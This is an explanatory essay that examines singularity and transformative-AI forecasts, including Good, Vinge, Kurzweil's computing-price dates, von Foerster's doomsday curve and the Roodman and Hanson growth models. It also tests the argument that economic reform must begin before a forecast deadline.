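# The Singularity as an Economic Deadline, and the Forecasts of When Transformative AI Arrives

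## The singularity and the argument for a deadline

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence makes change so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future stop working. Some people who expect it predict a date and conclude that governments must reorganise taxes, welfare, ownership and work by then. This conclusion depends on claims about computers, about how economies absorb new technology and about how long institutions take to change, and a person can accept some of these claims and reject others.

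### Good's intelligence explosion

The usual starting point is an argument by the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

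Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can already make human brains more easily in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary human intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

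The philosopher David Chalmers later defended a version of the argument, set out as numbered premises, in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that before long there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human. Soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only if there is no "defeater", which Chalmers defines as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He allows "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon" to mean within decades.

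Good's reasoning gives the order of events but not their dates. He separately thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and he labelled his conclusions as mainly his opinions.

The argument was linked to the economy almost from the start. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people would no longer need to work after the explosion. One estimate put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at no less than £100 billion, and in 1965 Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". He added that the value could instead be negative, because the human race might become redundant.

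### Vinge's window

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, gave the singularity its name and its best-known early date. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and largely on that basis Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or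 after 2030.

He expected that, as the singularity approached, automation would take over higher and higher level jobs, a shrinking elite would do the truly productive work, and the old predictions of "true" technological unemployment would finally come true. He also explained how he might be wrong. If brains compute far more than most researchers supposed, or if engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, leaving the world with some very powerful machines but no runaway progress.

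### Three things the word means

Vinge and Good were describing different things, and the word "singularity" has come to cover both of them and a third besides.

Vinge used "technological singularity" to mean the point past which the models people use to anticipate the future no longer work, because minds greater than theirs are driving events. He traced the word to a conversation that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958. In it, John von Neumann described accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential.

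Good's idea is a loop in which AI systems improve AI systems and each round of progress speeds up the next. Chalmers treats this as the core sense of "singularity", but "intelligence explosion" is the unambiguous term for it.

In mathematics, a curve has a finite-time singularity if it rises to infinity at a definite date. Chalmers quotes an illustration that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 1996, in which computing speed doubles after two years, then after one more, then after six months, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone working in the field expects growth to reach infinity; they expect the model to stop matching reality before then. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without reaching infinity, so even a very fast feedback loop need not have a mathematically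 special date.

One of these meanings can hold without the others. A self-improvement loop can stop after a few rounds, and superhuman intelligence could arrive through biology, with no machine designing another. Yudkowsky (2007) divided the field slightly differently, into an "event horizon" school, an "intelligence explosion" school and an "accelerating change" school. Members of the last school hold that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky observed that the modest versions of the three views support one another but the strong versions conflict. For example, extending today's computing trend to describe the year 2099 assumes that superhuman minds will not alter the trend and that people can foresee what such minds will do.

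### The milestones

Most current forecasts concern more specific events than the singularity, most commonly the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forecasters define AGI differently, but it broadly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Google's definition, reproduced in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines it as systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work in many different fields.

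The loose definition of AGI makes claims about its arrival hard to compare. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", and Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, said that he personally thought "we're there". *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away that same year. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level cognition over a broad range of abilities. These executives may disagree about what current systems can do, or only about what AGI means.

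*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, introduced transformative AI and defined it by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition with three alternatives. AI would qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or over half of all wages as of 2016. Finally, it could itself be the driving technology, as with advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons. A system could therefore be transformative without being AGI if it excelled in a few important fields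 but lacked many other human abilities. The jobs test concerns what AI *could* do, however, and Karnofsky acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other.

The economic singularity, a term coined by the writer Calum Chace, is the narrowest of these ideas and the most directly about work. Chace (2025) defines it as the point at which almost no one can find paid work, because machines can do whatever people do for money more cheaply, better and faster. He distinguishes it from the technological singularity, which he defines as the arrival of superintelligence, and expects the two to be a few years apart.

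One survey shows why forecast dates for different milestones are not directly comparable. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task and when labour would be fully automated. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2047 for the first question and 2116 for the second. Both answers come from the same survey, so the 69-year gap cannot be due to one survey having more optimistic respondents than another. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, since full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines once they are capable of the work. Quoting 2047 as the date by which jobs will have gone therefore confuses the two questions.

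### The argument for a deadline

Companies that build AI now raise the economic question themselves. Google DeepMind launched an institute in September 2026 on the premise that AGI is close, with an agenda ranging from safety to giving everyone a stake in AI-driven growth (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Chace goes further, calling for preparation "now" and describing 2040 as a reasonable possibility for the economic singularity.

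1. The milestone will arrive around a certain date.
2. The economy will be transformed soon after.
3. Institutions take longer to change than the time left.
4. Reform afterwards will be harder or impossible.

Therefore reform must start now.

The choice of milestone determines which premise needs more support. If the milestone is the economic singularity, premise 2 is true almost by definition, so the argument depends on premise 1. If it is AGI in Google's sense, an early date is easier to defend, but someone must also show that a capable machine soon changes what people earn. The argument fails if its date comes from a forecast of capability and its consequences come from the definition of the economic singularity.

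**The date (premise 1).** This premise fails if the milestone comes much later than the stated date or never comes. Vinge's levelling-off of hardware would have that effect, as would any of Chalmers's defeaters. The premise also fails if no available method can be used to predict when the milestone will come, even if it is near. A proponent can instead claim only that the milestone has a real chance of arriving by the date. Karnofsky did this in May 2016, when he put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at at least 10% and rejected any confident timeline. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where officials prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. This weaker argument resembles a case for insurance, and it fails only if the probability is too small, or the preparation too expensive, for preparing to be worthwhile.

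**The transformation (premise 2).** This premise would fail if AI reached the milestone but the economy changed slowly or modestly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) allows that AGI may be a "normal technology", with effects that are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and that arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt. The premise also combines two effects, faster growth in output and a fall in what people earn by working. If output grew faster but earnings did not fall, much of the case for new welfare systems would be unsupported. The premise could also fail if the upheaval began before the milestone, since transformative AI can precede AGI. A deadline tied to AGI would then be too late.

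**The time available (premise 3).** This premise compares a reform's lead time, from the decision to adopt it until it works, with the time left before the transformation. If the transformation were ten years away, a reform with a lead time of six years could wait another four, while one that needed ten years would have to begin today. One that needed fifteen would be five years late even if it began today, but starting later would make the delay longer. The premise fails if lead times are short, for instance because governments act much faster in an emergency than in ordinary years. Very early dates pose a different problem for the argument. Sarma and colleagues observe that events may overtake institutional preparation entirely if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right, although they treat this possibility as a reason for urgency.

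**The risk of waiting (premise 4).** Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity but people could set its initial conditions. Premise 4 is the same idea applied to institutions, that people may be unable to make arrangements later that they can still make beforehand. It is false if governments can still tax and citizens can still make them do so. It is even more clearly false if the transformation makes reform easier. Chace himself expects that production costs may fall so far that taxing the machines' owners to support everyone else need not be an unbearable burden. I. J. Good thought the machines would create social problems but might also be able to solve them.

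Even if all four premises hold, starting now makes sense only if people can already tell which reforms the later economy will need. On a strict reading of Vinge's horizon, nobody today can know what would work after the singularity. The argument therefore requires a milder singularity, in which change is too fast for legislatures but still predictable enough to plan for.

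## Kurzweil's dates and the price of computing

The best-known dates for the singularity come from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He first published the 2029 date in 1999 and explained both dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Asked in June 2024 why he had been right about AI when others were not, he pointed to a chart of how much computing a dollar buys and said he had used it for most of his predictions (transcript in Science Friday, *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, 2024).

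Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is that a computer will pass a Turing test, meaning that judges who converse with it by text will be unable to tell it from a person. He has a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under rules stricter than most versions of the test. He uses "singularity" to mean a vast expansion of human intelligence through merger with machines, which is different from Good's feedback loop and not quite the same as Vinge's horizon.

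### From cheap computing to 2029

Kurzweil measures computing in calculations per second (cps). In 2005 he believed that the cps a dollar could buy was doubling every year, whereas a doubling had taken three years in the early 1900s and two years by mid-century. He attributes this to a "law of accelerating returns", by which each advance in computing makes the next one easier to design. The trend had already continued through electromechanical relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, so he expected it to outlast the silicon chip. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024) objects that the history of technology is full of diversions and dead ends. His chart averages over many of those, but past successes in changing hardware do not guarantee that the next change will arrive on time.

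He then needs a figure for the brain, and Kurzweil gets it by scaling up from parts that researchers had already imitated in software.

- The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs about 10⁹ instructions per second to match the image processing in the retina. The whole brain is about 75,000 times heavier than that piece of tissue, which gives roughly 10¹⁴.
- Lloyd Watts, who modelled hearing, put the cost of locating sounds at 10¹¹ cps. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10¹⁴.
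- A University of Texas simulation of 10⁴ neurons in the cerebellum took 10⁸ cps, or 10⁴ per neuron. With 10¹¹ neurons in the brain, the total is 10¹⁵.

To be cautious, Kurzweil assumes that a computer would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do what the brain does. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10¹⁹.

A personal computer in 2005 could perform a little over 10⁹ calculations per second (cps), and Kurzweil's chart projected that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ cps by 2025. He moved that date up to about 2020 by assuming that engineers would use specialised chips and idle computers connected over the internet. He allowed about another decade for the software, which put his forecast at the end of the 2020s.

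### From 2029 to 2045

The second date compares all the computing hardware made in a year with all human brains. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a reconstruction by the research group AI Impacts, follows the steps, and they match the book:

1. Ten billion people at 10¹⁶ cps each make 10²⁶ cps.
2. By 2030 the world spends $10¹² a year on computing, which is 10⁹ lots of $1,000.
3. In the early 2030s each $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ cps, or about 10²⁰ with specialised chips and borrowed computers. A year's production is therefore 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ cps, at least equal to all human brains.
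4. By the mid-2040s each $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps, so a year's production is 10³⁵ cps, a billion times all human brains.

Kurzweil calls the fourth step the singularity and dates it to 2045. The multiplication is correct, but the last step requires very fast growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, or one about every five months if the early 2030s means 2032. Starting from 10²⁰ takes twenty doublings, at about eight months each. The 2045 date therefore requires both the more generous starting figure and a doubling time well under a year. In the book's own appendix, $1,000 doesn't buy 10²⁶ cps until around 2049.

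AI Impacts also points out that the argument counts the hardware made in a year when it should count all the hardware in use. This makes little difference, because if production doubles every year, half of all the computing capacity ever built is less than a year old, and counting the rest would bring the date forward by at most a year.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Kurzweil argues that his date barely depends on the brain estimate. If the estimate were a thousand times too low, computing would need ten more doublings. That would take ten years at one doubling a year, but he says eight because he expects the doubling time to keep shrinking. An estimate a million times too low would delay the date by about fifteen years, and one a billion times too low by about twenty-one.

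The same method works for his other assumptions. In the table, the rows on the brain, spending and the threshold use his rate of eight years per factor of a thousand. The two rows on doubling time start from 10²⁰ cps for $1,000 in 2032.

| Assumption changed | New date for the singularity |
|---|---|
| Brain needs 10¹⁴ cps, not 10¹⁶ | about 2040 |
| Brain needs 10¹⁹ cps, not 10¹⁶ | about 2053 |
| World spends $100 billion a year, not $1 trillion | about 2048 |
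| Threshold is a million times human intelligence, not a billion | about 2037 |
| Threshold is a trillion times human intelligence | about 2053 |
| Price-performance doubles every 12 months | about 2052 |
| Price-performance doubles every 16 months | about 2059 |

Moravec's forecasts show the same insensitivity. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that in the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach the 10¹³ operations per second he then thought the brain performed by 2020 or 2030. A decade later he had raised the requirement to 10¹⁴ and cut the price to $1,000, a hundredfold increase in computing per dollar. His new date was still about 2030, because computing costs had started falling faster.

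Slower growth would affect Kurzweil's dates more than an error in the brain estimate, because it lengthens every doubling. The evidence since 2005 points to slower growth. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when the earlier book appeared, and that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months. Doubling every year from 2005 to 2023 would have multiplied it by about 262,000. In the Science Friday interview, he put the latest figure at 135 billion cps per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which is about a seventieth of what the 2005 book expected by 2020. Reaching 10²⁶ cps for $1,000 would take a little over 39 more doublings, which at sixteen months each would end in the mid-2070s.

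Kurzweil could answer that this leaves out software. He said in March 2025 that the true gain is the hardware gain multiplied by the software gain, since better programs get more from the same chip. If software efficiency also doubled every sixteen months, the combined gain would double every eight, and the threshold would be reached around 2050. But the 2005 calculation did not include software gains, and a forecast that does needs a measured rate of software progress as well as a chart of prices.

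### Why the curve does not supply the date

An exponential curve has no particular point where it starts to rise sharply. Suppose a quantity doubles every year. On an ordinary chart of its first twenty years, the line looks flat until near the end, then rises steeply. On a chart of the first thirty years, the bend appears ten years later and the earlier rise looks flat. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, the same data form a straight line. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that the world had entered the "sharply steepening part" of the curve in the early 2020s. That describes how the curve looks on a chart ending in the present, and people could have said the same at any earlier date.

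His full model grows faster than an exponential but still never becomes infinite. In the 2005 appendix, computing power V is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, W, and W grows in proportion to V:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW.

The solution is an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil then lets the resources spent on computing grow exponentially too, which makes W a double exponential, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. He also shows that if W's growth rate were proportional to W squared, W would reach infinity at a definite date. He rejects this model because matter and energy seem finite and because a double exponential fits his data. In *The Singularity is Nearer* he says that "singularity" is a metaphor and that he does not expect infinite rates of change.

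The curve has no special date, so 2045 has to come from the threshold of a billion. Kurzweil says only that matching human intelligence in the early 2030s would not yet be a profound enough expansion of it. AI Impacts finds it unclear why machines equal to all of humanity would not already change the world profoundly. It suggests that a billion makes more sense as an upper bound, by which point something disruptive should already have happened. This objection matters to anyone who takes 2045 as the deadline for economic reform, because wages could be affected as soon as machines can do people's work, which on Kurzweil's account would be sixteen years earlier.

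### What Kurzweil says now

Kurzweil has kept both dates, but his prediction for 2045 has changed. In 2005 he predicted that new machine intelligence that year would be a billion times all human intelligence. He later said, in a statement quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, that people would multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. In an October 2025 lecture at MIT, reported in MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*, he described the gain as a millionfold.

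The newer threshold is easier to reach, but falling hardware prices alone still would not reach it by 2045. If a millionfold expansion means 10²² cps per person, on $1,000 of hardware each, the sixteen-month trend reaches that level in about 2058. Starting from the lowest brain estimate, 10¹⁴ cps, moves the date to about 2049.

In October 2024 the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked Kurzweil why he expects the singularity to come so long after human-level AI. Kurzweil replied, in an interview transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), that human-level machines would be like having more humans, whereas the singularity requires people to merge with AI. He expects tiny robots in the brain to begin connecting people to AI in the 2030s. He also rejected the idea of a sudden takeoff once AI can improve itself, and expects the change to remain exponential. The later date therefore now depends on when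 brain implants will work, which cannot be predicted from computing prices.

The same collection includes a March 2025 talk in Barcelona in which Kurzweil said AGI would arrive by 2029 and called 2045 "a conservative estimate". By AGI he means a machine that can do anything humans can do at least as well as any human, a stricter standard than Google's "most cognitive tasks". In early 2026 Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a promotional newsletter by Diamandis, still attributed both dates to him. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted him that November on extending human thought with machines, but without a date.

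Kurzweil has been less consistent about how much computing the brain requires. In the June 2024 interview he said he had estimated "about a trillion" calculations per second (cps) for human-level performance, one ten-thousandth of the figure in his 2005 book. At the price he quoted, a trillion cps costs about $7, so by that estimate affordable hardware had been available for years. He may have meant a trillion cps per dollar, which the trend would reach in about 2027 or 2028.

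### Whether hardware is enough

A fast computer needs the right program to be intelligent. In the 1970s, John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, believed that existing computers were already powerful enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. If he was right, forecasters cannot use computing prices to predict when AI will arrive, because nobody can extrapolate the date of a discovery.

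Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". In 2005 he expected the software methods to come from studying the brain. By his account, the resolution of brain scanning was doubling about every year and scientists were quickly turning the scans into working models. In published answers about the book, he expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. AI Impacts notes that the technologist Paul Allen disputed this account of how fast understanding of the brain grows. It also notes that Kurzweil never compares the pace of software with that of hardware in years, so he does not show that the software would be ready in time.

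Moravec had a different reply to McCarthy, which does not depend on neuroscience. He argued that researchers find methods by trying them, and they can try only what their machines can run. For decades, AI researchers used computers that performed about a million instructions per second. The available power began to rise around 1990 and reached a hundred million instructions per second by the middle of the decade. Moravec reports that robots then began to succeed at things that had been "impossible dreams", such as driving long distances fast. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) argues more generally that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware.

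Later events fit Moravec's reply better than Kurzweil's original route. Developers built language models such as GPT-4 by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text, without first working out how each brain region works. Kurzweil now credits new algorithms and "big data" for the breakthroughs. Cheap computing made such training affordable, so McCarthy's view that 1970s machines were sufficient looks wrong in practice. But researchers also had to invent the algorithms and gather the data, and Moravec's observation gives no estimate of how long that takes once the hardware exists.

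The weakest step in Kurzweil's derivation of 2029 is his assumption that human-level software would follow affordable hardware by about ten years. Moravec expected the hardware by about 2030 but wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that machines would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, a gap of about twenty years. A delay that long would move Kurzweil's date for human-level AI from 2029 to about 2040, even with the same computing prices and the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

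## Dates read off long-run growth curves

Kurzweil had to choose a threshold to get a date because his curve never reaches infinity. Other forecasters fit curves that reach infinity at a specific date, and use that date as their forecast. They have mostly fit these curves to world population and world economic output, because historians have rough estimates of both going back thousands of years.

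### How the equation gives a date

Let A be the size of whatever is growing. The standard equation for its growth is

dA/dt = kAʳ

where dA/dt is the amount added each year, k sets the pace and r measures how strongly growth depends on size. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, kAʳ⁻¹. When r = 1, this rate is k whatever the size of A. Growth is then exponential, with a fixed doubling time, and A never becomes infinite. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A does. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

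To find the date of infinity, add up the time that each small increase takes. An increase of dA takes dA/(kAʳ) years, and the sum from the starting size A₀ to infinity is

t* = A₀¹⁻ʳ / (k(r − 1)).

Suppose A₀ = 1 and k = 0.02, so that growth begins at 2% a year.

| r | First doubling | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.7 years | never |
| 1.1 | 33.5 years | 500 years |
| 1.5 | 29.3 years | 100 years |
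| 2 | 25 years | 50 years |

With r = 2, the doublings take 25 years, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, so the quantity becomes infinite after 50 years in total. Lowering r to 1.1 delays this to 500 years. Yet the first doubling at r = 1.1 is only about a year shorter than under exponential growth, which never reaches infinity. A forecaster who had seen only that doubling would need very good data to tell the two kinds of growth apart.

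### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The best-known date of this kind was Friday 13 November 2026. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had over the previous two thousand years. All three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois.

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate. They can cooperate against nature, so a larger population may live better and grow faster. To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve

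N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is the solution of the growth equation with r at about 2.01, which makes the growth rate almost proportional to the population. The estimates typically lay about 7% away from the curve, and the statistical error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The exact day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

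Population growth soon stopped accelerating. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) dates the peak growth rate to 1963, at over 2% a year, while *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) dates it to 1968, at 2.1%. By 2020 the rate was below 1%. The UN projects 0.83% growth and a population of 8.3 billion for 2026 (Statistics Times, *World population*, 2026). The 1960 formula gives about 480 billion for the middle of that year.

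The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction well before the population total did. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, or 1.5% in 1960, 2.1% in about 1980 and 2.9% in 1993. Actual growth was faster in the 1960s and slower by 1980, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s. The total took longer to fall behind because it had been ahead of the formula. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's population figures remained fairly accurate until around 1993. Anyone who checked only the totals would therefore have seen the forecast appear to hold for 25 years or more after the growth rate peaked.

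Cohen says the forecast failed because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. The curve assumed a fixed relation between population and growth, and the 5.5-year margin of error measured only how precisely the old population estimates located the date if that relation held. The estimates covered two thousand years of mostly poor societies, so fitting them closely could not show how richer families would behave.

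The authors may not have been surprised, since their article ends by calling for control of fertility, with families of just over two children. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026), who discussed the article with von Foerster, recalls that the forecast was tongue-in-cheek. On Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolation fails when a system can regulate itself, and to persuade people to act. An economic deadline taken from a curve has the same difficulty, because people who believe it have a reason to change the behaviour behind the curve.

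### Kremer on people and ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained more fully why growth might speed up. More people have more ideas, and once someone has an idea, everyone can use it. While most people live near subsistence, better technology mainly feeds a larger population, which has still more ideas. Kremer extended the population estimates back a million years and found that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports an estimate by Kremer, based on data up to 1960, that corresponds to r = 2.22.

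The demographer Ronald Lee had published a similar model in 1988, with the same feedback between population and technology. In Lee's equations growth can get faster forever without reaching infinity, whereas Kremer's equations can produce infinity at a definite date. The two models describe history in much the same way, so whether they give a date depends on the form of the equations chosen.

Kremer's feedback weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Alexander (2019) calls 1960 the year "the singularity was cancelled", because economic growth stopped producing extra people to do research. He suggests that AI could restore the feedback by turning money into researchers directly. If so, the failure of the 1960 forecast would not rule out a later acceleration, but the date would depend on when AI could do the research.

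### Hanson's growth eras

The economist Robin Hanson models the same history as a series of periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. He explained the model for general readers in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008.

| Era | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over previous era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | 9 | |
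| Farming | about 900 years | 7 | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 10 by 2008 | about 60 times |

Hanson calculates that if the next transition sped up growth by 60 to 250 times, the world economy would double in a week to a month, but his own round figures give about three weeks to three months. He argues that only an innovation affecting nearly the whole economy could do this. The most likely candidate is a machine that replaces human mental work, which he expected to come from computer copies of scanned brains.

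Hanson estimates the date of the next transition by counting doublings of the economy in each era. The industrial era had already had more doublings than either earlier era, which would make the next transition overdue. Comparing it instead with the growth of animal brains, which doubled sixteen times before humans appeared, he gets a transition by around 2075. But six more doublings at fifteen years each would take until nearly 2100, so the date is imprecise even under his own assumptions. Hanson also calls the evidence for eras before hunting and gathering very speculative, and his model doesn't explain why an era should end after a particular number of doublings.

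His estimate of the warning time matters more for reform. If the next transition were proportionally as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth. Two years after that, it might have grown a millionfold. A government that waited for clear evidence in the output figures would have about three years before annual doubling began.

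### Roodman's median of 2047

In June 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a growth curve to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His figures run from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The early figures are necessarily crude. For 10,000 BCE, he multiplies four million people by $400 each to get $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars. By 2019 output was about $74 trillion. Roodman's preferred estimate corresponds to r = 1.55, well above the threshold of 1.

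Roodman's model also includes random shocks, so each simulated history differs. He hoped this would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Instead, in simulations starting in 2019, the probability of never reaching infinity was about one in 10⁶⁹. The estimated median date for reaching it was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of sixteen years either way. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson gives a more usable result from the same model, a 50% chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

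Roodman shows that growth accelerates in a fairly ordinary economic model once investment can improve technology. In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment raises every input to two units. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation's investment is four times as large, so it adds four units to each input, making six. Each input has tripled, so output rises ninefold, to 36. Robert Solow's standard growth model doesn't accelerate this way because its labour and technology grow at fixed rates, whatever happens in the rest of the economy.

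The range around 2047 understates the uncertainty. It reflects only how precisely the data fix the median, and leaves out both how widely random shocks could spread the actual date and the possibility that the model might have the wrong structure. When Roodman ran the model from 10,000 BCE, the median date of infinity was 1527 CE, but one simulated history reached infinity before 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE.

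Roodman then tested the model by fitting it to the data before each observation and simulating what came next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulations, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution broke with earlier history. All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the simulations.

By a rough calculation, growth has fallen behind the curve. A smooth curve with r = 1.55 that reaches infinity in 2047 has a growth rate of 1/(0.55 × years left), which is about 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026. In Roodman's figures, output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. Similarly, world population was still close to von Foerster's curve around 1980, but its growth rate had already dropped below the curve's.

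A reader's comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argues that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point, and that this is not much of a puzzle. Roodman accepts that the best model of the past may not be the best model of the future. But he points out that earlier slowdowns ended in new bursts of innovation, and that economists have no comparably simple theory of why growth in the richest countries has been so steady for two centuries. He does not expect infinite output, because new technologies take time to spread, but output could still become enormous. He considers AI the most plausible cause of another economic explosion.

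### Ord on the time for one round of improvement

Delays are also central to Ord's August 2026 analysis, which applies growth equations to AI systems that improve AI systems. Under the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, growth is faster than exponential only if r is above 1, and A then reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on using a power of A. If dA/dt is A log A instead, A follows a double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve, and remains finite on every date. This might happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. However, only a narrow range of equations produces faster-than-exponential growth that stays finite, and slightly stronger feedback would make A reach infinity at a finite date again.

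The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time that improvements take. An AI system has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can do the same, so progress comes in steps. Ord calls the time for one step the generation time. If the generation time has a minimum, however short, only a finite number of steps can happen before a given date. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total is finite.

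A true blow-up therefore needs generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. Rounds lasting 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to two years, so infinitely many fit into that period, and an improvement of one unit per round is enough to reach infinity. Rounds lasting 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit. Only finitely many fit into any finite period, so no finite improvement per round is enough, however quickly the improvements grow. Yudkowsky's illustration fits infinitely many doublings into four years because each doubling of computing speed halves the time to the next.

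Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can approach zero. Developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades, and improving the main stage of a language model's training takes months. An AI can revise some of the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains from those revisions alone to run out quickly. He finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI shortens the generations, then settle into a faster exponential and later level off. Growth would not become infinite at any date on that path, but the path could still be dangerous. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

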